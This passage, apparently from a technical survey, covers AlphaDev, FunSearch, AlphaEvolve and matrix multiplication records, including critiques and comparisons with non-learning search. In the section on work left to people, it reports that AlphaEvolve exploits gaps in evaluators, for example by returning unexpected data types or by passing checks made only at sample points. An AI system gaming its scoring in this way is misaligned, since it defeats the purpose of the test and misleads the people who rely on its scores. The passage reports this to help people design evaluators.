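| 2 | Compare p with r | Sets the flag | 3, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | If p was at least r, copy r to s | s holds the smaller of A and C | 3, 1, 2, 2 |
| 4 | If p was at least r, copy p to r | r holds the larger of A and C | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| 5 | Copy s to p | p holds the smaller of A and C | 2, 1, 3, 2 |
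| 6 | Compare s with q | Sets the flag | 2, 1, 3, 2 |
| 7 | If s was at least q, copy q to p | p holds the smallest number | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| 8 | If s was at least q, copy s to q | q holds the middle number | 1, 2, 3, 2 |

AlphaDev leaves out line 5, so p still holds A when the program reaches line 7. If line 7 copies q into p, it overwrites the old value of p, so that value doesn't matter. If line 7 does nothing, the smaller of A and C must be less than B. C is at least as large as B, so the smaller value must be A, which p already holds.

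Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp examined AlphaDev's other fixed-length sorts and found that each was the standard translation of a sorting network. Each instruction AlphaDev saved was a copy it could leave out because a register already held the right value.

The claim that no program can sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions depends on which instructions the program may use. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a 14-instruction program that contains a loop. It also gives a 15-instruction program without branches, which uses arithmetic to combine the results of three comparisons into a single number, then looks up each item's destination in a table. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) confirmed the minimum of 17 for programs that only copy, compare and conditionally move values, which is a narrower claim than the AlphaDev paper's wording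 suggests.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, and AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine took 6 to 29 per cent longer in his tests. Ullrich and Hack compared the best routine from each and found AlphaDev's slightly faster on its own but slightly slower inside quicksort.

### The change to the C++ library

DeepMind's team translated the routines for three, four and five items from assembly into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the standard C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to these routines in over a decade. For five items, the team chose a 43-instruction program over its shortest, which had 42, because the longer one led to more efficient C++.

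Mankowitz and Michi announced that the library's sorting was up to 70 per cent faster for short sequences and about 1.7 per cent faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. Both figures are consistent with the published benchmarks, which cover three processors and three types of number. The new code cut running time by 59 to 79 per cent for sequences of five items.

Most of that gain probably came from removing branches, as Codish and colleagues had proposed in 2015. The clearest evidence is the four-item sort, where AlphaDev only matched the human benchmark of 28 instructions, yet the library's routine took 57 to 75 per cent less time after the change. The old library code was much slower than the best human routine available. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the improvement to both branch-free code and the swap move, but do not separate their effects. Putting ordinary sorting networks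 into the library would probably have given most of the same benefit.

The 1.7 per cent figure matches one of nine results for lists of 262,144 items. The others range from 2.8 per cent faster to 1.2 per cent slower. The slowdown was for decimal numbers on an Intel Skylake processor, where the new code was also slightly slower at four of the five other list lengths of 16 items or more. Still, a saving of about one per cent is worthwhile in a function that runs this often.

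### Decoding and hashing

AlphaDev's largest measured gain over a human benchmark was in decoding VarInt, a compact format for whole numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers. VarInt splits a number into groups of seven bits and stores each group in a byte. The byte's eighth bit shows whether another byte follows. The number 300, for example, takes two bytes, 10101100 and 00000010. To decode it, a program removes the eighth bit from each byte and joins the seven-bit groups in reverse order.

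Programs usually need one instruction to check the eighth bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev found that a single instruction can do both by adding a negative number. In the example, adding −128 to the first byte changes it from 172 to 44, which clears the bit, and also sets a flag that records whether the bit was 1. The resulting program has no branches and runs about three times as fast as the open-source version on single values. But the team checked correctness on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses, so the evidence that the decoder always works is weaker than for the sorting routines.

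On a programming-competition problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction program took 12 per cent less time than a 13-instruction human solution because it replaced multiplications with faster additions and subtractions. An evaluator that only counted instructions would have rejected it.

Mankowitz and Michi also report a hashing function that is 30 per cent faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. Hashing turns data into a short code that a program can use to find the data quickly. Google released the function in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. The *Nature* paper mentions hashing only as a possible application, so this result lacks the detailed benchmarks that support the sorting claims. In the announcement, Mankowitz and Michi also acknowledge that assembly becomes a limitation as programs grow, and say that the team was exploring C++ instead. AlphaEvolve later optimised code in higher-level languages.

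### Random search with a head start

To test whether reinforcement learning was necessary, the team built AlphaDev-S, which replaces it with random changes to a program. AlphaDev-S might swap two instructions or alter one, and it usually keeps the change if the program makes fewer errors or gets shorter. It had at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev, and the team tuned its settings extensively.

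AlphaDev-S never found a correct sorting routine when it started from an empty program. But when it started from a correct, nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for three, four and five items in less time. It found the three-item sort in 0.4 seconds, while AlphaDev took about six minutes. Good sorting networks for these sizes already existed, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for anyone who only wanted a shorter version.

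AlphaDev found faster programs than AlphaDev-S for the variable-length sorts, even when AlphaDev-S had a head start. AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs, while AlphaDev-S explored up to 31 trillion. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that random search stays too close to its starting point.

A difference in objectives probably explains part of the gap. AlphaDev optimised for running time, while AlphaDev-S optimised for length and timed its correct programs only at the end, so its objective was often wrong for programs with branches. Timing a program after every random change would have taken AlphaDev-S far too long. AlphaDev avoided this problem by learning to estimate running time, which is the strongest reason in the paper to prefer a learning system.

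### GPT-4 and the three-item sort

In June 2023, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported that GPT-4 had found the same saving in the three-item sort when he prompted it. GPT-4 was a general language model from OpenAI, not one trained specifically to optimise sorting routines.

The task is much easier if the search starts from the human routine, because the only change needed is to delete one of its 18 instructions. A simple script with no neural network could try every deletion on all 13 test inputs in 234 runs. AlphaDev had to build the program from scratch, and AlphaDev-S failed at this completely.

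The episode is good evidence that a general model could recognise a redundant instruction in a short program, but weak evidence that it could have replaced AlphaDev in 2023. Papailiopoulos knew that a shorter routine existed and what it looked like, and one success is little evidence of how often GPT-4 would find a saving that nobody had found before. The episode also didn't test the longer routines with branches, where AlphaDev had its clearest advantage over random search.

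### Enumeration without learning

Ullrich and Hack pose a more serious challenge, because their method also starts from an empty program. It builds programs one instruction at a time and tracks what each partial program does to every possible order of the numbers. For three numbers, that means six sets of register contents. If two partial programs leave the same contents in all six cases, the search keeps only one. It also drops any program that has overwritten its only copy of a number, since no later instruction can restore it.

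The search then favours programs that have made the most progress. A compare-and-swap step turns some unsorted orders into the same partly sorted one, so the number of distinct orders falls as sorting proceeds. At each length, the search discards programs that have too many distinct orders left compared with the best program one instruction shorter. The strictest form of this rule makes the search much faster but discards some of the best solutions.

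| Method | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev, from an empty program | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | About 1,050 minutes |
| AlphaDev-S, from a nearly optimal program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | About 345 minutes |
| Ullrich and Hack's enumeration | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

Ullrich and Hack ran their search on an ordinary computer, while DeepMind's times come from its TPU systems. Ullrich and Hack solved a slightly easier problem, because they left out the instructions that load and store the numbers, which AlphaDev had to place itself. That simplification is unlikely to explain why their search was a hundred times faster on much weaker hardware.

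Enumeration also gave information that AlphaDev could not. For three items, it found all 5,602 of the shortest programs, so Ullrich and Hack could time every one. Although all have the same number of instructions, the slowest took 10.9 milliseconds in their test and the fastest 5.8. AlphaDev's best entry took 6.7. For four items, a slower search that discarded no possible solution took two weeks and proved that no program using the available instructions is shorter than the usual sorting network, which is why AlphaDev had only matched the human benchmark there.

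These results show that a specialised learner was unnecessary for short, branch-free sorts, but not that general-purpose search is enough. Ullrich and Hack also tried standard logic solvers, planning programs and an existing random-search tool. Several of these found routines for sorting three items, but none found one for four. Their own method succeeded because they knew enough about sorting to give the search a measure of progress, which AlphaDev's network had to learn. They did not attempt routines with branches.

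Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp instead used logic solvers to check which copying instructions in a sorting network are redundant. They matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for three, four, six and eight items and beat it for seven, with 74 instructions against 76. They also extended their method to networks of 128 items, far beyond AlphaDev's range. But they knew what to look for because they had studied AlphaDev's programs. For five items, AlphaDev's program is still one instruction shorter because it also reuses a register filled while loading the numbers from memory, a possibility their software does not yet check.

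## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: evolving programs with language models

Like Ullrich and Hack's enumeration, FunSearch relies on people's knowledge of the problem. A person writes the routine parts of a program, and a language model rewrites one short Python function that the quality of the result depends on. AlphaEvolve extends the idea to whole files of code.

### One open function in a fixed program

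FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. Lists are added position by position, starting again from 0 after 2. Geometrically, each list is a point, and no three points in a cap set lie on a line. With n = 2 there are nine points, and (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set. Any fifth point would complete a line, as (2, 2) does with (0, 0) and (1, 1).

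Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

The program builds a cap set greedily. It computes a priority for every point, then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest, adding each one that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the priority function, which at first gives every point the same value. The fixed part, which the team calls a skeleton, guarantees a valid cap set whatever the priorities are, so a poor function only leads to a smaller set. When the team removed the skeleton on a related problem and had the model write code for the whole ordered list of points, the results were markedly worse.

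The model, Codey, is a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code, but not on cap sets. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, the worse one named priority_v0 and the better one priority_v1. The prompt ends with the first line of priority_v2, and Codey fills in the rest. An evaluator then runs the new program. It discards programs that crash, take too long or produce invalid output, and scores the rest. The published results took on the order of a million generated programs, typically with 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators running in parallel.

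To keep the pool varied, FunSearch splits it into separate groups called islands. Each island starts with a copy of the user's program and evolves on its own. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best programs and empties the lower half. It then restarts each empty island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This keeps FunSearch from using computing time indefinitely on lines of development that have stopped improving.

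Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It chooses a group at random, giving a group with overall score s the probability

P = exp(s/T) / (sum of exp(s/T) over all groups)

The number T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups have scores 10 points apart, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen when T is 10, and about 148 times as likely when T is 2. T falls steadily as the island fills up, then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between trying many groups and concentrating on the best. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

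### Cap sets and other records

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only 4 of 140 runs reached it. The team simplified the winning function by hand and got an explicit description of the set.

A broader question is how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. The nth root of the largest cap set's size in n dimensions gives a growth rate per dimension, and the capacity is the smallest number that this rate never exceeds. The 512-point set doesn't improve the lower bound on the capacity, because the eighth root of 512 is about 2.18, while the known set in six dimensions already gives about 2.20.

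To raise the lower bound on the capacity, the team used FunSearch to look for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The first raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the set's 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, a far smaller space, and reached 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years. The proven upper bound is 2.756, so the increase from 2.2180 closed about 0.4 per cent of the gap between the bounds.

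Most of that improvement depended on people noticing a pattern in a short program. The pattern would have been harder to find in the list of 792 vectors that the program generates.

FunSearch also improved a record in information theory. Suppose a channel carries 11 symbols arranged in a ring, and a receiver can mistake each symbol for either neighbour. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report a set of 754 four-symbol messages that the receiver can never confuse with one another, six more than the previous best.

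### Why a program can be easier to find than an object

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains the advantage with the problem of finding a graph that has 50 points and as many lines as possible, but no closed loop of three or four lines. A standard search starts from a random graph and adds or removes one line at a time, keeping the changes that help. Each attempt takes little compute, so the search can make a huge number of them, but it easily gets stuck on a messy graph that no single change improves.

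The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular and can be described by a short program. Many of the messy graphs probably have no short description, so a search over short programs is less likely to get stuck on them. Several different programs can also generate the same good graph, and the search needs to find only one. However, calling a language model takes far more computation than changing a line in a graph. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* estimates that this reduces the number of candidates by a factor of thousands or even millions, so the programs have to be much better guesses.

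FunSearch's results fit this explanation. Fewer than 1 per cent of the full-size admissible sets with 12 coordinates have the symmetry the team noticed. Yet three of five runs found a full-size set, and all three sets had it.

The team also compared FunSearch with a logic solver on admissible sets of five sizes, running 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver succeeded only on the smallest size, or on the three smallest when given restrictions that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. FunSearch succeeded on four sizes without such help, and on the fifth after the team imposed the symmetry. However, these problems have regular answers, so program search should do best on them.

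### Packing items into bins

FunSearch can also evolve a rule for making decisions. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. The first-fit rule puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and the best-fit rule puts it in the bin with the least room that can still hold it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority.

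The table shows how many extra bins each rule used, as a percentage of a lower bound on the number needed if all the items were known in advance.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1, the smallest standard set | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR4, the largest standard set | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

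(The Weibull distribution is a pattern of item sizes that resembles many real scheduling problems.)

The evolved rules often put an item in the fullest bin that can hold it only if the fit is tight. Otherwise they usually choose a roomier bin, which avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. All ten runs on Weibull data produced rules that beat both first fit and best fit. Part of the advantage comes from evolving the rules on items from the same distribution as the test items, whereas first fit and best fit do not adapt to item sizes. Still, the rule FunSearch evolved on lists of 5,000 items worked even better on lists of 100,000.

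### One edit through AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve changes only the code that the user marks with special comment lines before and after each block. This starting code must run, but it can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number. The user also writes a function called evaluate, which runs the evolved code and returns one or more named scores, where higher is always better.

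Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The marked blocks include the network's design and the training settings. The scores are the proportion of images classified correctly, a measure based on the network's errors, and the average of the two.

AlphaEvolve begins each round by taking from its database a program to improve, called the parent, and other programs that may provide ideas. In the example, the parent is right on 86.2 per cent of images and has an average score of 0.624, compared with 79.6 per cent and 0.513 for an earlier program. The parent uses residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their input to their output, while the earlier program uses plain layers.

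AlphaEvolve puts programs and their scores into a prompt, together with rules for the answer's format and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers. They can also supply alternative wordings, which AlphaEvolve chooses among at random to get more varied answers. Optionally, the language model suggests instructions for its own prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

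In the example, the model's answer starts by proposing a larger network, which could learn more complex features, and a way to reduce overfitting (doing well on training images but poorly on new ones). It then gives two edits. One replaces the parent's three residual blocks with six. The other replaces Adam, the method that adjusts the network's weights during training, with AdamW, which also pulls the weights towards zero.

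Each edit has a search part, which copies the old lines exactly, and a replace part, which contains the new lines. AlphaEvolve finds the old lines in the parent program and substitutes the new ones. This lets the model change a few places in a long file without rewriting the rest. For very short code, or when a complete rewrite makes more sense, users can have the model return the whole block.

An evaluator then runs the new program, and if the result is promising, AlphaEvolve adds the program to the database, where later prompts can use it as a parent or an example. Novikov and colleagues don't report a score for this edit, and it could easily have failed, since a larger network takes longer to train and may overfit more. The explanation doesn't need to be right, because AlphaEvolve selects programs by their scores.

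Useful edits accumulate over many rounds. The search program behind some of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication results, for example, took 15 mutations.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve used two Gemini 2.0 models, Flash and Pro. Flash was faster, so AlphaEvolve could try more ideas in the same time, while the more capable Pro occasionally produced better ones.

### Staged tests and a varied pool

To avoid wasting computing on weak candidates, AlphaEvolve first tries new programs on a small scale to catch faulty code. Users can arrange the main tests in order of difficulty, so that a program reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. For example, an image classifier might have to do well after a minute of training before it gets an hour. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours on one candidate if many machines share the work so that the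 search doesn't stall.

Some desirable qualities, such as simplicity, are hard to measure with ordinary code. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade programs on these qualities, and either include the grades among the scores or use them to reject programs.

AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about speeding up calculations on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A long program can then survive even if a short one has a better score, because the two don't compete directly. Novikov and colleagues name both methods as inspirations but don't give the exact selection rule, so this part is harder to check in AlphaEvolve than in FunSearch.

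Novikov and colleagues found that optimising for several measures often improved results even on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, which gives the model more varied examples.

### What changed from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
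|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10 to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the best available |
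| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, feedback and other context |
| Measures to optimise | One | One or several |

The limits in the right-hand column have since changed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and unexpected. Better models and fuller prompts probably explain part of it, but a search with a thousandth of the samples could still use more compute. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a FunSearch experiment with two million programs takes 160 evaluators two days and costs about $800 to $1,400. That is about 7,700 processor-hours, or 14 seconds per program. At 100 compute-hours per candidate, AlphaEvolve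 would use as many hours on 77 programs. This comparison is rough, since most problems don't need such long tests and an hour on one kind of machine isn't equivalent to an hour on another.

The evidence that FunSearch gains nothing from larger models is thin. The *Nature* paper's supplement compares Codey with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, on the task of finding a full-size symmetric admissible set with 15 coordinates. Codey succeeded in two of five runs and StarCoder in none, although StarCoder's best sets still improved on the old bound for the capacity. Random edits without a language model did worse, even after more than 50 million programs. A comparison of two models from 2023 can't establish that a much stronger one would make no difference. AlphaEvolve did worse in its developers' tests when they replaced its mixture of models with a single small one.

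Davis also doubts that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve really differ in which programming languages they can use. Codey's web page listed more than 20 languages, so nothing obvious prevented FunSearch from using them, and he found no sign that AlphaEvolve had evolved anything but Python. He is probably right about FunSearch but wrong about AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues describe direct edits to a circuit written in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and to the intermediate code that a compiler generates.

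### Evolving the object, a constructor or a search program

AlphaEvolve can approach the same problem in several ways. Consider the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a flat surface, six coins fit around a seventh. In higher dimensions, the answer is mostly unknown. A user could have AlphaEvolve evolve:

- the list of sphere positions itself, as older evolutionary methods would
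- a constructor, which is a program that computes the positions from scratch, as in FunSearch
- a search program, which gets a fixed amount of time to look for a good arrangement
- search programs and arrangements together, so that each new program starts from the best arrangement so far and tries to improve it

Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructors work better for highly symmetric answers, because short programs can describe them, and search programs for irregular ones.

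A search program also makes better use of a compute-intensive language model, because one call produces a program that can test millions of arrangements without further calls. This matters most when candidates can be scored quickly, since conventional search would otherwise do better by trying far more of them.

When each program starts from the best arrangement found so far, early programs tend to make large improvements to random or simple arrangements, while later ones fine-tune arrangements that are already good. The final result often comes from several programs run in sequence, so running only the last one from a random start may not reproduce it.

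These search programs are hard to interpret. People can still study the arrangement a program finds, but the program itself doesn't provide the kind of clue about symmetry that FunSearch's constructor did. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also describes a "generalizer mode", in which a program must produce a good answer for any size n and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. This mode could produce a general rule directly, which AlphaTensor could not do. It worked better when AlphaEvolve saw its earlier solutions only for small n, perhaps because limited data encourages simpler ideas.

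Bäuerle and colleagues report that Google's in-house specialists got better results on the kissing number problem with a time-limited search that updated the points and the search function together than by asking for the points directly.

### The work left to people

Besides the starting program and the evaluator, a user has to supply a problem statement in ordinary language. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, but the team included Adam Zsolt Wagner, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, and the mathematician Terence Tao. Bäuerle and colleagues found that in-house specialists spent many months learning how to pose problems so that AlphaEvolve could make progress. They also studied 11 outside mathematicians who had access for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, so they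 probably revised and repeated many of them.

Evaluators need particular care because AlphaEvolve can exploit gaps in them. Some programs wrongly received high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Another common gap is checking a condition at only a limited number of points. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere, an evolved function can pass even if it is negative between the points checked.

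A correct evaluator can still guide the search poorly. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch scores a near miss no higher than an arrangement that is far off. A score based on the distances between cylinders let AlphaEvolve build on smaller improvements, and the search was faster and more successful.

Google has automated some of the preparation. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues tested, a user describes the problem, and a coding assistant drafts the starting program and the evaluator. The user can run both in a short local test, while another agent looks for known ways of cheating the evaluator. These checks can catch mistakes before a full run, which may take thousands of model calls over several days. In Google's internal tests, both the users' descriptions and the assistant's drafts sometimes contained mistakes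 at first, so people still had to check and revise them.

Users can also give hints, and a small one can have a large effect. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite q-by-q grid such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. When the team told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, it eventually found several ways to do so. For q near one million, ignoring constant factors, these are about 14 million and one billion points, respectively.

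The hint was only that such a set existed, not how to build one. Mathematicians knew this because they had already solved the problem for grids of certain sizes, whereas on an open problem they could only guess at a target. Other kinds of expert advice also helped. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was a specialist in the problem.

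Davis raises a similar concern about AlphaEvolve's many settings. The white paper doesn't report how much human time or how many attempts the results took, so he could not tell how well the system works without expert tuning. The later mathematical paper answers part of his criticism by documenting failures as well as successes and giving preparation times, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do with the system.

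### Problems that a machine can grade

Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions for FunSearch to work well. The evaluator must be efficient, the score must show how much better one candidate is than another, and the user must be able to isolate the part of the program to improve. AlphaEvolve relaxes the conditions on efficiency and isolation, since its tests can take hours and it can change whole files. It still needs an informative score, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when small steps don't lead to steady improvement.

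AlphaEvolve's announcement suggests applications in materials science and drug discovery, but describes the system as limited to problems whose solutions can be written as algorithms and checked automatically. A language model could judge solutions instead, but Novikov and colleagues had not optimised AlphaEvolve for that.

Davis objects to calling AlphaEvolve general-purpose and describes its range as "remarkably narrow". That description fits the kinds of questions AlphaEvolve can address, since each must be posed as a search for code with a higher computed score, but it fits the subjects less well, since they include geometry, chip design and the scheduling of computing jobs. Drug design would be difficult even with a simulator as the evaluator, because AlphaEvolve could exploit the simulator's errors as it exploits gaps in a mathematical test, and finding those errors might take laboratory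 work.

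## Matrix multiplication records after AlphaTensor

A small matrix multiplication scheme is easy to check but hard to find, so researchers have tried many kinds of search. They have used AlphaTensor's specialised network, AlphaEvolve's general language models and several hand-built programs on the same matrix sizes, which allows a more direct comparison of the three approaches than any other problem does.

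### The solver that AlphaEvolve rewrote

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve an ordinary numerical solver and had it improve the solver's code, rather than having it play TensorGame. Such a solver fixes the number of multiplications in advance, say 48 for two 4×4 matrices, and fills the lists u, v and w of every term with random numbers, 2,304 in total for 48 terms. The solver then adds up the terms, measures how far the sum is from the multiplication tensor, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. If the error reaches zero, the numbers describe a correct scheme.

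Usually it doesn't. The solver gets stuck where no small adjustment helps, or it settles on awkward decimals that give only an approximate scheme. Most of AlphaEvolve's changes deal with one of these problems:

- The new solver adds random noise to the numbers, to the adjustments and to the target. The noise on the numbers fades away by the end of the run.
- It replaces some of the numbers at random while measuring the error, which encourages exploration.
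- It penalises numbers that are far from a whole or half number. The penalty starts at zero and grows during the run.
- It shrinks large numbers. Above a threshold, only a tenth of the excess counts, so with a threshold of 2, a value of 3 becomes 2.1. The threshold falls and rises again every 2,000 steps.

AlphaEvolve also changed the starting values and the range of settings to try. A specialist in numerical optimisation would recognise most of these techniques. The finished solver, which took 15 mutations to produce, combines them.

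The evaluator scored each solver by running it on several matrix sizes from many random starts. For each size, it recorded the fewest multiplications the solver reached and the share of starts that reached that number. Recording the share meant that AlphaEvolve could build on a change that made the solver much more reliable, even if the change didn't immediately break a record. The evaluator also rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, so any scheme that passed was exact.

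The solver reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes, by one to three each. It also matched the records of 23 for 3×3 matrices and 93 for 5×5. At least one of the 14 results follows from another. Multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 one amounts to two 4×4 products side by side, so the new record of 96 for that size follows from the new record of 48 for 4×4.

### What 48 multiplications save

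The result for 4×4 matrices attracted the most attention because Strassen's scheme, applied twice, had held the record at 49 since 1969 outside arithmetic modulo 2. To multiply two 4,096×4,096 matrices, one can apply a 4×4 scheme six times over, since 4⁶ = 4,096. The number of multiplications is then:

- 64⁶, or about 68.7 billion, for the schoolbook method
- 49⁶, or about 13.8 billion, for Strassen's scheme
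- 48⁶, or about 12.2 billion, for AlphaEvolve's

The new scheme therefore saves 11.6 per cent of Strassen's multiplications at this size, and the exponent falls from about 2.807 to about 2.792.

Earlier schemes also used fewer than 49 multiplications, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but like Winograd's, which uses 48, they can't be applied recursively. AlphaEvolve's scheme can be, but its original form needs complex numbers. It still gives exact answers for real matrices, but multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

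About a month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this drawback in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, using a change of basis that eliminates every i from the scheme. The change of basis had to make all 48 terms free of complex numbers at once, and the scheme's symmetries made the search for it manageable. They divide the terms into a family of 16 and a family of 32, each of which can be generated from a single term, so the team had to check only two terms and four symmetries. The resulting scheme contains fractions such as 1/2 and 1/8, so it works in any number system that allows division by 2. The same technique removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication scheme for multiplying 3×4 by 4×7 matrices.

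In another footnote, Dumas and colleagues credit an earlier paper with announcing a similar result for 4×4 matrices. This casts some doubt on Novikov and colleagues' claim that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find such a scheme.

Multiplications are also only part of the cost. The operation count that Dumas and colleagues give implies 315 additions and scalings of blocks each time their scheme is applied, while two levels of Strassen's original scheme take 198 additions. If the recursion continues down to single numbers, a 4,096×4,096 product takes about 132 billion operations in total, against about 97 billion for Strassen's. (A second version, which works in a different basis, needs roughly 86 billion, ignoring smaller terms.)

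The first version is still worthwhile at the top levels of the recursion, where the blocks are large. Each step saves one block multiplication but requires 117 extra block operations. If the blocks are multiplied in the ordinary way, the saving outweighs the extra operations once the blocks exceed about 60×60. However, AlphaTensor's experiments on real chips showed that such operation counts can be poor predictors of running time. Rounding error also matters in practice, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents another 48-multiplication scheme designed to reduce it.

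### Did the general system beat the specialised one?

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "goes beyond" AlphaTensor despite being general-purpose. This is true for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, where AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications, but as a comparison of the two approaches the claim is much weaker than it sounds.

The white paper's main table lists 16 sizes and the previous record holder for each. The holders include Strassen, numerical solvers and hand-built searches, but not AlphaTensor. AlphaEvolve made 14 improvements but only matched the best known number of multiplications for 4×5 by 5×5, where AlphaTensor had made its largest saving among the small sizes.

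AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 was never part of the competition for these records. A solver that makes small adjustments can't search for schemes modulo 2 directly, because each entry can only be 0 or 1.

AlphaTensor couldn't have found AlphaEvolve's scheme either, because AlphaTensor's preset coefficients excluded both i and 1/2. The code changes published by AlphaEvolve's developers show that its starting program already used complex numbers. AlphaEvolve therefore deserves credit for searching that space better, but its developers chose the space. AlphaTensor might also have found a 48-multiplication scheme if it had been given a longer list of coefficients.

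The developers also improved the results for some matrix sizes by adding their own ideas to the starting program, such as randomness in the evaluation function. The 4×4 result did not need this. AlphaEvolve came almost three years after AlphaTensor, and four people, including Alexander Novikov and Matej Balog, co-wrote both papers, so they knew from experience what had limited the earlier system.

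It isn't clear which system used more computing. AlphaTensor's 1,600 actors ran for about a week, or roughly 270,000 actor-hours for one training run. AlphaEvolve would use 100,000 compute-hours on a thousand candidates if each took the 100 hours that Novikov and colleagues consider feasible. But they don't give the actual total for the matrix experiments, and an actor-hour isn't the same unit as a compute-hour. The AlphaEvolve figure also excludes the computing used to train Gemini.

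AlphaEvolve showed that a general system could start from a standard solver and match or beat the best known multiplication count for every size up to 5×5 by 5×5. Most of the records it was compared against at those sizes no longer came from AlphaTensor.

### Flip graphs: a search without learning

In December 2022, two months after DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced a competing method that uses no neural network in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*. It starts from a correct scheme, usually the schoolbook one, and makes random changes that keep it correct.

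The basic change is a flip, which applies to two multiplications that share a factor. Suppose a scheme computes a₁b₁ and adds it to c₁, then computes a₁b₂ and adds it to c₂. After a flip, the first multiplication is a₁(b₁ + b₂), which still goes to c₁. The second is still a₁b₂, but the scheme now adds it to c₂ and also subtracts it from c₁. The unwanted a₁b₂ in c₁ cancels, so the answers are the same. In general,

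a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ (c′ − c)

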